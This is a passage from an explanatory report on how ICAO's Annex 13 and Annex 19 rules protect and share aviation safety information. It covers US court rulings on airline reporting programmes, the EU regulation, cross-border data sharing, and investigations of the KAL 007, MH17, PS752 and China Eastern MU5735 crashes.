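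### When an authority can lift the protection

Appendix 3 allows three exceptions, for misconduct, justice and safety, and a competent authority has to decide whether one of them applies.

The misconduct exception applies when facts and circumstances reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity, as national law defines them, may have caused the event. The authority need not prove the misconduct or weigh the damage that release might do to future reporting. The manual describes gross negligence as serious disregard for an obvious risk, whether or not the person fully appreciated it. Wilful misconduct means doing something while knowing it is wrong or not caring whether it is.

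This exception has two weaknesses. First, as under Annex 13, an honest mistake has less protection in a country that punishes carelessness as a crime. Second, according to the manual, a court, an administrative body or a prosecutor will usually decide whether the exception applies, and will often have to assess the report itself to do so. A prosecutor could therefore read a pilot's account, find a reason to suspect him, and release the account for use against him.

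The justice exception is closer to Annex 13's balancing test. After reading the material, the authority must find that its release is necessary for the proper administration of justice and that the benefits outweigh the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the future supply of safety material. The manual discusses a plaintiff suing an airline who asks for general access to its safety files, hoping to find something that makes it look bad. The plaintiff should have to say exactly what he wants and show that it is relevant and unavailable elsewhere. If the court grants access, it should restrict who else can see the material.

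The safety exception has the same two steps, except that the release must be necessary for safety. States can already act on protected material, so this exception probably matters most when outsiders need the material itself. Suppose a mechanic reports cracks in bolts from a supplier that sells to only two airlines. The regulator cannot usefully warn the other airline without naming the supplier, and naming it would make the mechanic's employer easy to work out. The regulator could still release the report if it judged the danger great enough.

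In all three cases, the authority must consider whether the source consents, but a refusal does not bind it. If it allows the material into legal proceedings, safeguards such as closed hearings must apply.

ICAO lets states choose different authorities for different situations. The manual suggests a government department for requests from the public, a court for lawsuits and the aviation regulator for its own safety actions. For files that an airline holds, it suggests the airline's safety manager or a panel of managers and employees. Letting the regulator and the airline decide is quick and practical, but each then decides whether it may use material that it wants to use. An employee representative on the panel reduces that problem at an airline, but a regulator has no equivalent check unless national law lets people appeal to a court.

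### People whom someone else names

ICAO's manual says that Annex 19 does not protect people or organisations that a report merely mentions, though states can extend the protection to them. If a first officer reports that her captain ignored two warnings, she is the source and the captain is only mentioned. Unless the state has extended the protection, the captain depends on protection meant for the first officer.

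The captain may be better protected than the manual implies. Appendix 3 bars the use of protected data in proceedings against "employees, operational personnel or organizations", without requiring them to have filed the report. On that wording, his airline could not use the first officer's report to dismiss him unless an exception applied. But officials drafting a law are likely to follow the manual's narrower reading, and a captain who wanted to rely on the broader one would have to persuade a judge.

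The gap also affects reporters. The controllers' union told Congress in 1979 that people hesitate to file a report that may get a colleague into trouble. A report on a cockpit error usually involves two people, so a law that protects only the reporter gives the other person a reason to object.

### One file in four hands

Suppose an airline's monitoring programme records that a crew flew an approach 20 knots too fast, and the flight later ends in an accident. The table shows what happens to the file as it passes to others.

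| Who holds it | ICAO rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The airline | Annex 6, which tells states to protect the sources of such programmes on Annex 19's principles | The airline can retrain the crew but should not punish them, unless an exception applies |
| The regulator, if the airline shares the file voluntarily | Annex 19, chapter 5 and Appendix 3 | The regulator can act to reduce the danger but cannot use the file to fine anyone, unless an exception applies |
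| The accident investigators | Annex 13 for their analysis of the file, while Annex 19's principles still protect the programme's sources | The analysis stays secret unless it passes the balancing test |
| A court | Annex 19's exceptions for the airline's copy, Annex 13's balancing test for the investigators' analysis | The judge applies whatever national law has made of these rules |

When an Annex 13 investigation begins, only the records listed in paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 move from Annex 19's protection to Annex 13's. That list leaves out raw measurements such as airspeed. A lawyer who can't get the investigators' opinion of why a crew flew too fast can therefore still ask the airline for the recorded speeds, and may be able to work out much of the opinion from them.

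### From advice to rules

ICAO first offered these principles as advice. Its 35th Assembly, in 2004, noted that many countries' laws might not adequately protect safety information. ICAO's *Legal Guidance for the Protection of Information*, which became Attachment E to Annex 13, told states what their laws "should" do. ICAO moved the guidance to Annex 19 when it created that Annex in 2013. In March 2016, the Council adopted Amendment 1, which turned the guidance into binding Standards in Appendix 3, applicable from 7 November 2019.

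The change from "should" to "shall" strengthened the protection, and Appendix 3 also protects organisations, which the older ban on proceedings did not mention. But the misconduct exception widened. Attachment E limited it to people who intended to cause damage or knew that damage would probably result. Appendix 3 dropped that requirement and added criminal activity. A pilot who never realised he was in danger would have kept his protection under the old advice, however careless he had been, but can lose it under the present rule.

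The rule on publishing also became looser. Attachment E called for any disclosure both to comply with privacy law and to be de-identified, summarised or aggregated. Appendix 3 joins those two conditions with "or", so a state could apparently publish a name if its privacy law allowed it.

The Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025, and governments have until 26 October 2026 to tell ICAO where their rules will differ from the amended Annex. It leaves the principles and exceptions in Appendix 3 essentially as they were. Its main effects on protection come from other parts of the Annex:

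- The old definition of safety data covered material that "is used" for safety, and the new one covers material that "could be used", so it clearly includes data that nobody has analysed yet.
- The state authorities that run a country's safety programme, including its accident investigators, must now have access to the national collection of safety material. Previously ICAO only recommended this.

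More officials will therefore be able to see the material, but the limits on how they can use it still apply. ICAO planned to publish its first detailed manual on Annex 19's protections in the last quarter of 2026, seven years after the rules became applicable.

### Airline reports in American courts

US courts have ruled on whether people suing an airline can obtain the reports its pilots filed through the company's own programme. The main rulings came before Appendix 3 took effect, so they did not violate it, but they show how much a country's law can differ from it.

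American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995, killing 159 people. The airline refused to give the victims' lawyers 23 documents from a reporting programme it had started with the FAA and its pilots' union the year before the crash. It first claimed a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some US courts grant to companies' candid internal reviews. Judge Marcus of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected the claim in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (1997), partly because the airline had prepared the documents to share with the FAA and the union.

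Marcus then created a new privilege for such reports. Without one, he reasoned, pilots might stop writing them, and future litigants would gain nothing because the evidence would not exist. The victims' lawyers replied that pilots would keep reporting to avoid FAA penalties, but Marcus answered that the programme also collected reports of hazards the FAA would never have discovered by itself. The lawyers offered to keep the documents sealed and the pilots' names hidden, but he thought pilots would still be less frank if they knew an opponent in court might read their reports. The lawyers also feared that airlines would use the programme to hide what they had known about a danger. He found this fear legitimate but not persuasive at that stage, because he presumed that serious errors would leave other records.

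The lawyers could overcome the privilege by showing a particular need for information they could not get elsewhere, and Marcus accepted that older reports might reveal whether the airline already knew of hazards on the way into Cali. He told the airline to give him the documents so that he could read them privately if the lawyers showed that need. This test closely resembles the justice exception that ICAO adopted 19 years later. According to Aviation Week's *Cali Crash Judge Upholds Airline's Right To Withhold Safety Information*, a lawyer for the airlines' association said that no federal judge had previously upheld an airline's right to withhold such reports.

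Other courts did not follow him. Comair Flight 5191 crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, on 27 August 2006, and the victims' lawyers asked for the airline's reports. Comair admitted that Congress had not created a privilege for them, but asked the court to infer one from the statute that stops the FAA from disclosing information that airlines volunteer. In February 2008 Judge Karl Forester refused. As Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains, he found that the statute covered releasing information to the general public, not giving reports to the plaintiffs under a confidentiality order. The FAA's own regulation, completed after the Cali ruling, allowed disclosure under a court order.

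Comair warned that the programme would "wither and die". The Air Line Pilots Association and Southwest Airlines were among those that filed supporting briefs, Polek (2008) reported. Forester compared the argument to "cymbals banging together very loudly", according to Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008), and told the industry to take its worries to Congress or the FAA.

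The programmes survived, contrary to Comair's prediction. By late 2024, airline pilots had sent their companies' programmes 16,116 reports about Reagan National Airport alone. But pilots may still write more cautiously when a court could read their reports, and the number of reports doesn't show what they left out.

Judge William Skretny of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York reached the same conclusion as Forester in *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013). The case followed the crash of Continental Connection Flight 3407, which Colgan Air operated, into a house near Buffalo in February 2009. The crash killed 50 people. The plaintiffs asked for all of Colgan's programme reports since 2005, and Skretny ordered the airline to produce them. He pointed out that Congress had considered the fear that people would stop reporting and had not created a privilege, although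 it had created one for cockpit voice recordings.

An American cockpit recording therefore has a privilege that a pilot's voluntary report lacks, although the case for secrecy is stronger for the report because the pilot can choose not to write it. Skretny was probably right that Congress should decide which records are privileged, but the choice it made has little to do with how people decide whether to speak.

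Under Appendix 3, Colgan's reports would have been harder to get. The judge considered whether they were relevant and privileged, but not whether the plaintiffs needed them or how disclosure would affect future reporting. A request for every report over several years also looks much like the general search that courts should resist, according to ICAO's manual. The plaintiffs might still have obtained particular reports, such as those about earlier problems with the same crew.

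Rapoport and Teich (2023) make the opposing case in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation*, arguing that important facts about air disasters often come out first when the two sides exchange evidence before trial, not in the NTSB's investigation. They represent crash victims, and Teich helped win a $7.1 million verdict over the Lexington crash. If they are right, a strict secrecy rule would leave the public knowing less about what went wrong, as well as costing families compensation.

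Congress does give such reports some protection. The law firm Kaplan Kirsch notes that Congress exempted certain safety reports and data from the Freedom of Information Act. This stops a journalist from getting them from the FAA, but it does not stop a plaintiff from asking the airline for its own copy. American Airlines was already removing the names of the pilots and the airline from the reports it sent to NASA, so a report that a litigant might get from the company would be practically untraceable at NASA.

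### Europe and the rest of the world

The European Union legislated instead of leaving the question to judges. Its Regulation 376/2014 covers how people report events in civil aviation, how authorities analyse and follow up the reports, and how they protect the information. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the same rules cover a French pilot and a Polish one. But each country's judges and prosecutors apply those rules, and where the outcome depends on national criminal law, the two pilots may be treated differently.

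Protection is less consistent elsewhere. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Information Protection Toolkit* (2017) reports that aviation officials and companies in Asia, the Pacific and the Americas told Foundation staff that protecting information remained "a serious challenge" in many of the countries the staff visited. Those conversations took place before Appendix 3 became applicable.

ICAO also keeps a web page where states can post their laws on safety information and the decisions of their competent authorities. The page includes rules from Australia, Ireland, the United States and the EU, among others, but no decisions. ICAO has published no example of an authority applying any of Annex 19's three exceptions, whereas for Annex 13 a pilot can read 21 rulings that show how judges have weighed secrecy against disclosure.

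## How does safety information pass from one country to another?

Countries protect safety records unevenly, so a government that sends one abroad cannot be sure how a foreign court or newspaper will use it. Governments still exchange a lot of safety information, but they usually limit who sees it or remove the names first. The most detailed material goes to the few foreign officials who join an accident investigation.

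### Who takes part in an investigation

ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020), a since-replaced edition of Annex 13, gives roles to as many as five states. Suppose a Japanese airline leases a jet from an Irish company, which keeps it on the Irish register. A French company designed the jet and a German one assembled it. The jet runs off a runway in Brazil and breaks a wing. Brazil, the state of occurrence, must investigate, though it can delegate the work to another state or a regional body. Ireland is the state of registry, Japan the state of the operator, France the state of design and Germany the state of manufacture.

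Brazil must notify the other four as fast as it can, even before it has all the details. The notice includes the aircraft's registration, the airline's name and the captain's qualifications. Until 2010 it also included the pilot's name. The four states reply with whatever they know about the aircraft and crew, and each may appoint an accredited representative. The representatives work under the control of Brazil's chief investigator. They can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, attend the reading of the flight recorders, receive copies of documents and join the meetings that determine the causes.

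The representatives can bring advisers, including people proposed by the airline and the manufacturer. A designer's engineers may know things that Brazil's investigators don't, such as how the wing should fail, but they would also prefer a report that blamed the pilots. Any other state that supplies information, facilities or experts at Brazil's request can also appoint a representative, although Brazil may limit that person to the matters the state helped with.

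Only Ireland, as the state of registry, has a right under the Chicago Convention itself to be represented at the inquiry, because Article 26 mentions no other state's right to attend. The other states rely on Annex 13, so a government that had filed a difference from the relevant standard could exclude the state that designed the aircraft without breaking the treaty.

If the jet had crashed on the high seas, Ireland would have had to investigate. If it had crashed in Brazil and Brazil did nothing, Ireland would have been the first country entitled to ask to take over the investigation, followed in order by Japan, France and Germany. If Brazil didn't reply within 30 days, Ireland could treat that as permission, but its investigators might still not be able to reach the wreckage.

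### The consent rule

Accredited representatives and their advisers must not reveal the progress or findings of an investigation without the express consent of the state conducting it. Governments also may not publish, circulate or give access to a draft report or any document from the investigation unless that state agrees or has already released it. The main ban on disclosing investigation records, in paragraph 5.12, is addressed to the state conducting the investigation. The consent rule extends secrecy to copies held by other governments, but it also lets one government decide what the public learns and when.

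Suppose tests in France reveal cracks in a batch of the jet's wing bolts. The French representative cannot announce this. But according to a note in the Annex, the rule doesn't stop representatives from reporting to their own governments "in order to facilitate appropriate safety actions". French officials could then get airlines to replace the bolts long before Brazil finishes its report. They could not circulate the test results without Brazil's consent, so airlines would have to act without seeing all the evidence. The arrangement depends on goodwill, since ICAO does not count notes as part of its Standards and does not define an appropriate safety action.

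Any state must, on request, give the investigating state all the relevant information it has, but ICAO only recommends that the two states agree beforehand on how the recipient may use or disclose it. A cautious government would settle those limits before sending anything.

### Recommendations and data reports

Investigators who see a need for quick action must send safety recommendations at any stage, without waiting for the final report, to whichever authorities can act, including foreign ones. Other states taking part in the investigation may issue their own recommendations after coordinating with the state in charge. A state that receives a recommendation can reject it, but must reply within 90 days to explain what it is doing or why it will do nothing. Recipients of NASA's alerts have no duty to reply, and most of the alerts sent from 1999 to 2006 received no reply.

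States must tell ICAO about any recommendation that concerns a weakness that is likely to recur and could have serious consequences worldwide, and about the replies to it. ICAO records both in a public database.

ICAO also collects data on accidents. Within 30 days of an accident to an aircraft weighing more than 2,250 kilograms, the investigating state must send a preliminary report to ICAO and the other states involved. After the investigation, it sends ICAO a data report. For an incident, the state must send a data report only if it investigated and the aircraft weighed more than 5,700 kilograms. ICAO therefore learns of few near misses this way. No authority investigated the United flight that descended too early in October 1974, so ICAO would have received no report on it even under these rules.

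### The network of confidential systems

Reports of near misses travel, if at all, through bodies like NASA's. The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems (ICASS) group brings these bodies together to help new systems start, solve shared problems and exchange safety information. Membership is by invitation. CHIRP, a founding member, lists 14 programmes:

- in the Americas, the systems of the United States, Canada and Brazil, and a Central American one
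- in Europe, those of the United Kingdom and Spain, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's regulator
- in Asia, those of China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Singapore
- those of Australia and South Africa

China's member is the Sino Confidential Aviation Safety System (SCASS), which began in 2005. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group*, an apparently older list, also includes SCASS, along with the American and Taiwanese systems. Russia is on neither list.

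The group met in Tianjin, in mainland China, in October 2016. Taiwan's accident investigation agency sent two people, 任 and 楊 (2017), who wrote a report on the trip. Taiwan is not a member of ICAO, so a group of reporting bodies can include people whom a meeting of governments would leave out. Contact has not been constant, however. China sent nobody to the 2017 meeting, although it had hosted the previous one and was responsible for the minutes.

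Membership is weak evidence that SCASS works as NASA's system does. CHIRP says full members must be confidential and independent of commercial and regulatory interests, but its list includes a regulator. The ATSB mentions voluntary reporting and confidentiality but not independence. Neither body publishes a count of the lessons members have exchanged, so nobody outside the group can tell how much the Chinese and American systems have learned from each other. These exchanges are unlikely to accidentally expose anyone who reports to NASA, because NASA keeps no names to pass on.

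### Pooled airline data

Airlines also share records of ordinary flights. In the United States, they contribute to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), an FAA-funded partnership of government and industry. The NTSB had to ask the ASIAS board for data after the Washington collision. *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013) described the programme's work with similar partnerships abroad. ASIAS had agreed to share US airlines' experience of flying into 22 airport locations with a regional safety group for the Americas, whose teams represented those airports.

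Pooling protects airlines by combining their flight data. For example, if ten airlines contribute data on 20,000 landings at a foreign airport, and 60 of the approaches were too fast, the programme can tell the airport that the rate is 3 per 1,000 without revealing which airlines flew the fast approaches. But if only one airline in the pool serves that airport, the airport can tell whose rate it is.

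A similar group for Asia and the Pacific issued confidential safety reports in 2013 and 2015, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but it complained that member states answered few of its surveys and replied to fewer letters than it expected. Despite their rivalries, China, North Korea and South Korea all belong to ICAO's *Cooperative Development of Operational Safety and Continuing Airworthiness Programme* for North Asia, though it aims to improve safety in the region rather than to pool airline data.

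When countries share safety data, an airline may fear punishment by a foreign regulator as well as its own. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation proposed that the most advanced groups of states agree, in a memorandum of understanding, not to punish people or companies in one another's countries over shared information.

### ICAO's Code of Conduct

Governments, regional bodies and airlines can follow ICAO's *Code of Conduct on the Sharing and Use of Safety Information*, which grew out of a 2010 safety conference where delegates worried that states would stop sharing if others used their information for purposes unrelated to safety. The code is a policy that ICAO encourages states to follow, and it does not bind them as a treaty would.

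Recipients may use shared information only to improve aviation safety, which includes checking that the operations they oversee comply with the Chicago Convention and ICAO's Standards. They may not use it to gain an economic advantage. For example, a regulator that learns of lax maintenance at a foreign airline could look into it, but could not give the file to a domestic competitor to use in advertising.

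Other cases are harder to judge, because if the regulator grounds the foreign airline, the domestic one gains its passengers whatever the motive. The code has no test for separating a real safety measure from a commercial one, no body to hear complaints and no penalty. A state that suspects abuse can stop sharing, but it then loses whatever it was getting in return.

Under the code, the receiving state must give the information confidentiality equivalent to what the sender gives it, and follow equivalent principles on disclosure. A sender can therefore ask a recipient to exceed its usual standard, but only up to the level of protection the sender itself provides. Before disclosing information, the recipient should also consider whether doing so would discourage others from supplying it. The code does not override binding law, so a government whose courts can order it to produce a file cannot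 guarantee secrecy just by endorsing the code. The sender would do well to ask about those courts' powers before sharing information.

### From one airline's aircraft to a rival's fleet

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots and descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The flight was thought to be a JetBlue service from Cancún to Newark, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. It diverted to Tampa, and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*.

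Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and asked airlines to act at once. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. It ordered airlines to replace or modify, before the aircraft's next flight, one version of the computer that helps move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Under a bilateral agreement, EASA notified the FAA, which issued a matching order that day. The published version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, about 550 of which might need the work.

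If a Chinese airline flew the same type, China's regulator would have to issue its own directive, because EASA and the FAA cannot give that airline orders. But the airline would already have Airbus's alert, because manufacturers send these directly to the companies that fly their aircraft. The table shows how the information gets from the flight to this hypothetical airline.

| Who passes it on | What they pass on | What they leave out |
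|---|---|---|
| Airbus, in its public statement | The aircraft family and the effect of solar radiation | Which aircraft and airline |
| EASA, in its directive | A brief account of the event, the part numbers and the remedy | Airline, date, route, injuries and solar radiation |
| FAA, in its directive | EASA's account and remedy, with the number of US aircraft and the labour cost | The same as EASA |
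| ICAO, in the introduction to a paper for its Asia-Pacific safety team | The faulty computer, the radiation and the fact that people were hurt | Airline, date and route |
| China's regulator, in the imagined directive | Which part to replace, and by when | Everything about the original flight except the defect |

The omissions did little to hide JetBlue, since passengers had gone to hospital and the press soon worked out the flight. But they did not hinder other airlines. A mechanic in Shanghai needs to know the part number, but not who was on board or how the software works. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the first order in July 2026, still gives that number. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft were still waiting for the change. It helped that the remedy was cheap. The FAA estimated three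 hours of labour, or $255, per aircraft, though it had no estimate for parts.

If no one had been injured, the only account of what happened might have been a pilot's confidential report. A foreign operator could have used NASA's version of that report without the airline's name or the aircraft's registration, but it would have needed the make and model, which NASA also removed until 1995.

### Why states share

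The most practical reason for sharing safety information is that many countries fly the same aircraft, as the A320 case shows. A defect in a European design meant that about 550 aircraft on the US register might need work, and European airlines fly American designs, so each side needs the other's warnings. A country that reports a defect can also benefit directly, because the manufacturer can then correct the rest of that country's fleet. In 1962 ICAO's Assembly called on states investigating a crash to promptly tell the state of manufacture about anything that might reflect on the aircraft type's airworthiness.

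States also admit foreign airlines to their airspace, where a badly maintained aircraft could crash and kill people on the ground. They cannot inspect every workshop abroad, so they rely on other governments to supervise those airlines, and they need enough information to judge whether those governments do so. Their citizens fly on foreign airlines too, and if some die in an accident, their government will have to explain to the families what happened. ICAO's Annex gives such a state only limited access to the investigation, but that is more than it could otherwise demand.

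These reasons make sharing worthwhile even between governments that dislike each other, because neither has to trust the other to replace a faulty computer. They are weaker when the information concerns the conduct of the government that holds it. If a state's own controllers or air force caused a crash, telling other countries does little to improve its own safety, and it may have to pay compensation and admit fault.

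## What happened when distrustful states had to investigate a crash?

A government may control evidence that would expose something it wants to hide. Four airliner crashes between 1983 and 2022 killed 875 people, and in each case other governments had little reason to trust whoever controlled important evidence. Missiles brought down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near the Soviet island of Sakhalin, Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine and Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran. China Eastern Flight MU5735 dived into a hillside in southern China after its engines lost their fuel.

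### Korean Air Lines 007

The Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 with 269 people on board. It soon drifted north of its route, and over the next five hours it crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and reached Sakhalin. Soviet commanders took it for an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft, and ordered a fighter pilot to shoot it down. The airliner crashed into the sea off Sakhalin's south-west coast, killing everyone on board.

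The right to investigate the crash of Korean Air Flight 007 depended on where it had happened. The Soviet Union had the right under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention if the aircraft had crashed on Soviet territory, and South Korea had it if the aircraft had crashed on the high seas. The Soviet foreign ministry claimed the right, according to Martynov's review of its archives for the new Russian government, *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992). But on 8 September the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, told the Politburo that the search area was in neutral waters, according to the minutes in the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Session, Korean Air Flight 007* (1983). He still insisted that the missiles had struck over Soviet territory. ICAO later placed the main wreckage in international waters, but it could not determine whether the aircraft had been in Soviet airspace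 when it was hit.

Chebrikov counted 24 Soviet ships and 13 American and Japanese ones searching the same stretch of sea. The US government argued that South Korea had authorised only the United States and Japan to recover wreckage there. On 26 September Soviet officials gave some recovered objects to Japanese and American representatives at the port of Nevelsk, but they refused to let a South Korean attend. Soviet divers kept looking for the flight recorders and found them on 20 October, according to documents described in The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. The Soviet government denied for years that it had them.

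ICAO's Council had asked its Secretary General, Yves Lambert, to investigate. The Soviet delegation had orders to reject any ICAO inquiry, even into technical questions, and offer the Soviet inquiry's results instead. When Lambert visited the Soviet Union in November, the Soviet investigators told him they could not finish because the United States, Japan and South Korea had not supplied information. The Soviets had recovered the recorders about three weeks before he arrived. Lambert reported in December that his inquiry was incomplete because he had not received some important material, as South Korea's observer later reminded the Council.

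Other governments could establish part of what happened without the recorders. Japan released intercepted radio calls by the Soviet pilots, although this seriously harmed its intelligence agencies, according to the newspaper column *Japan Discloses Soviet Dialogue On Downed Jet*. The calls showed who had fired, but not why the airliner was so far off course. The Soviet government said the airliner had been spying.

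That gap helped the Soviet government. In March 1984 the ICAO Council condemned the use of force by 20 votes to two, with nine abstentions. Its president, Assad Kotaite, then told the head of the Soviet delegation that many representatives of developing countries had come to see some merit in the claim that the intrusion was deliberate. Martynov found this in the delegation's report to Moscow, and the delegation had reason to overstate its success. Diplomatic pressure didn't produce the recorders either. Thirteen governments suspended air services with the Soviet Union for two weeks to two months, and the United States closed the offices of the Soviet airline, Aeroflot.

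Russia released the recorders after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992 President Boris Yeltsin gave South Korean and American representatives 12 secret documents, including a transcript from the cockpit recorder, and accused earlier leaders of hiding them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Tells of Soviet Atrocities* (1992). South Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript instead of the recorder itself. Later that year they got the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape. ICAO says it received the original tapes in Paris on 8 January 1993.

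By then Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States had met in Moscow and asked ICAO to finish the inquiry. Its arrangements suited states that did not trust one another:

- Russia promised in writing to hand over the "original and unaltered" tapes, and did so in front of the other three states and the press, according to ICAO (1993).
- French experts read the tapes under ICAO's authority, and a Canadian laboratory read the recordings from Soviet command centres and Tokyo air traffic control.
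- ICAO's team checked the tapes for signs of alteration and compared them with recordings from the other governments.
- The team visited all four countries, including Russia's Ministry of Defence, and discussed its findings with all four before reporting.

The comparison was the most valuable of these safeguards because a forger would have had to make the cockpit tapes agree with American and Japanese recordings that Russia did not control. The investigators found no contradiction. However, they could not meet the fighter pilot and relied on articles that covered their questions.

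The data showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after take-off until the attack, so precisely that only the autopilot could have been steering. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to the navigation system when the aircraft was more than 7.5 nautical miles from its planned track, too far for the system to start following that track. Nothing suggested that they knew they were off course. The investigators also found that Soviet controllers had not tried to reach the crew by radio and had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft.

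The ICAO Council closed the inquiry on 14 June 1993 and, in *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993), thanked all the states concerned for their "full co-operation". Ten years had passed since the crash, and the states had used Annex 13 only as guidance. According to ICAO, the Secretary General had told the Council that the 1983 inquiry "did not constitute an Annex 13 investigation".

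The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a database of crashes, reproduces ICAO's conclusions alongside a different finding of "probable cause" by a commission that also had the recorder data. The commission suggested that the crew might have followed the route on purpose, though it admitted that it lacked conclusive evidence. It also defended the air force's efforts to identify the aircraft. Sharing the tapes let other experts judge the competing explanations, but it did not bring agreement on what the tapes meant.

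### Malaysia Airlines MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysian Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where the government was fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 283 passengers and 15 crew died, and 196 of them were Dutch, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*.

Ukraine, as the state of occurrence, delegated the investigation to the Netherlands within a week. The wreckage lay in separatist territory, outside either government's control, and the Dutch could not begin recovering it until November. The separatists took the recorders but gave them to Malaysian officials a few days after the crash. British investigators read the recorders for the Dutch Safety Board and found no sign of tampering.

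The Dutch used their right under Annex 13 to ask Russia for the raw data from its radar near the border, which might have shown the missile or another aircraft. Russia supplied a video of a radar screen and said it had not kept the underlying data because the crash happened outside its territory. In 2016, after the Dutch published their final report, Russia announced that it had found radar data and argued that the data cleared the separatists.

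In October 2015 the Dutch concluded, without needing the radar, that a warhead from a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile, had exploded beside the cockpit. They had found distinctive bow-tie-shaped fragments in the wreckage and in the bodies of the crew, and the cockpit microphones had recorded the blast. They also criticised Ukraine for closing the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, when MH17 was flying at 33,000.

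The safety report did not identify who fired the missile. Five countries pursued that question in a separate criminal investigation, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in their absence. Russia did not hand over the two Russians.

The Netherlands and Australia also took Russia to ICAO's Council, which decided on 12 May 2025 that their claims were "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. The Council found that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which was added because of KAL 007 and forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The two governments then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparation, and to supervise the talks so that Russia would have to act in good faith and keep to a timetable, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). Russia appealed to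 the International Court of Justice in September 2025 and continues to deny responsibility.

### Ukraine International PS752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died, and 138 of them were on their way to Canada.

Iran was the state of occurrence and had the wreckage, the recorders, the radar data and the soldiers who had fired. Ukraine could send accredited representatives as the state of registry and of the operator, and the United States could do so as the state of design and manufacture. Canada, whose citizens had died, could send only an expert with limited access.

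Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault. The next day Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said intelligence from several sources indicated that an Iranian missile had hit the aircraft, and the press published a video of the strike. On 11 January, three days after the crash, Iran's armed forces admitted that they had shot the aircraft down by mistake. They might have admitted it anyway, but by then they could not expect a denial to be believed.

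Iran kept the recorders for six months before French investigators read them in Paris in July 2020, with representatives of the other states present. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, attributed the attack to an air defence unit that misaligned its radar after moving, mistook the airliner for a hostile target and fired without its commanders' approval. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report didn't explain why such errors were possible or why Iran had left its airspace open that night.

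Iran met its formal duty to publish a report, though a few months late. A civil aviation agency in Tehran was poorly placed to question the Revolutionary Guards, who had shot down the plane, and the report left their conduct to military prosecutors. Canada appointed its own forensic team, which had access to intelligence but could not question Iranian witnesses. In June 2021 the team held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible but found no evidence that they had planned the attack.

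An Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces in 2023. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which had lost citizens or residents, sued Iran at the International Court of Justice that year and complained to ICAO in 2024. ICAO's Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice in April.

### China Eastern MU5735

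On 21 March 2022 a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou fell from 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. The aircraft crashed in China, was registered there and was flown by a Chinese airline, so China controlled the investigation almost completely. The United States could take part because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft.

The two countries worked together on the hardest technical task, recovering data from the plane's two heavily damaged recorders. The NTSB's laboratory extracted four audio files from the cockpit voice recorder and sent them to the Chinese authorities without keeping copies, according to Sofokleous10's *Νέα δεδομένα για τη συντριβή Boeing 737 στην Κίνα* (2026), a Greek news report. The NTSB did keep a report it wrote on the data in 2022.

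China's final report on the China Eastern crash was due in March 2023, if possible. Investigators had not published it by May 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared since. Chinese authorities have reportedly cited national security (The Straits Times, *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel*). The regulator did not respond to a request for comment, but had earlier rejected suggestions that someone crashed the aircraft on purpose.

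On 1 May 2026 the NTSB released its report under the Freedom of Information Act. The consent rule in Annex 13 would have let China keep the file closed for as long as it wished, but US law requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation after two years if the other country has not finished investigating. The data showed that the fuel switches of both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising, and that the engines then slowed down.

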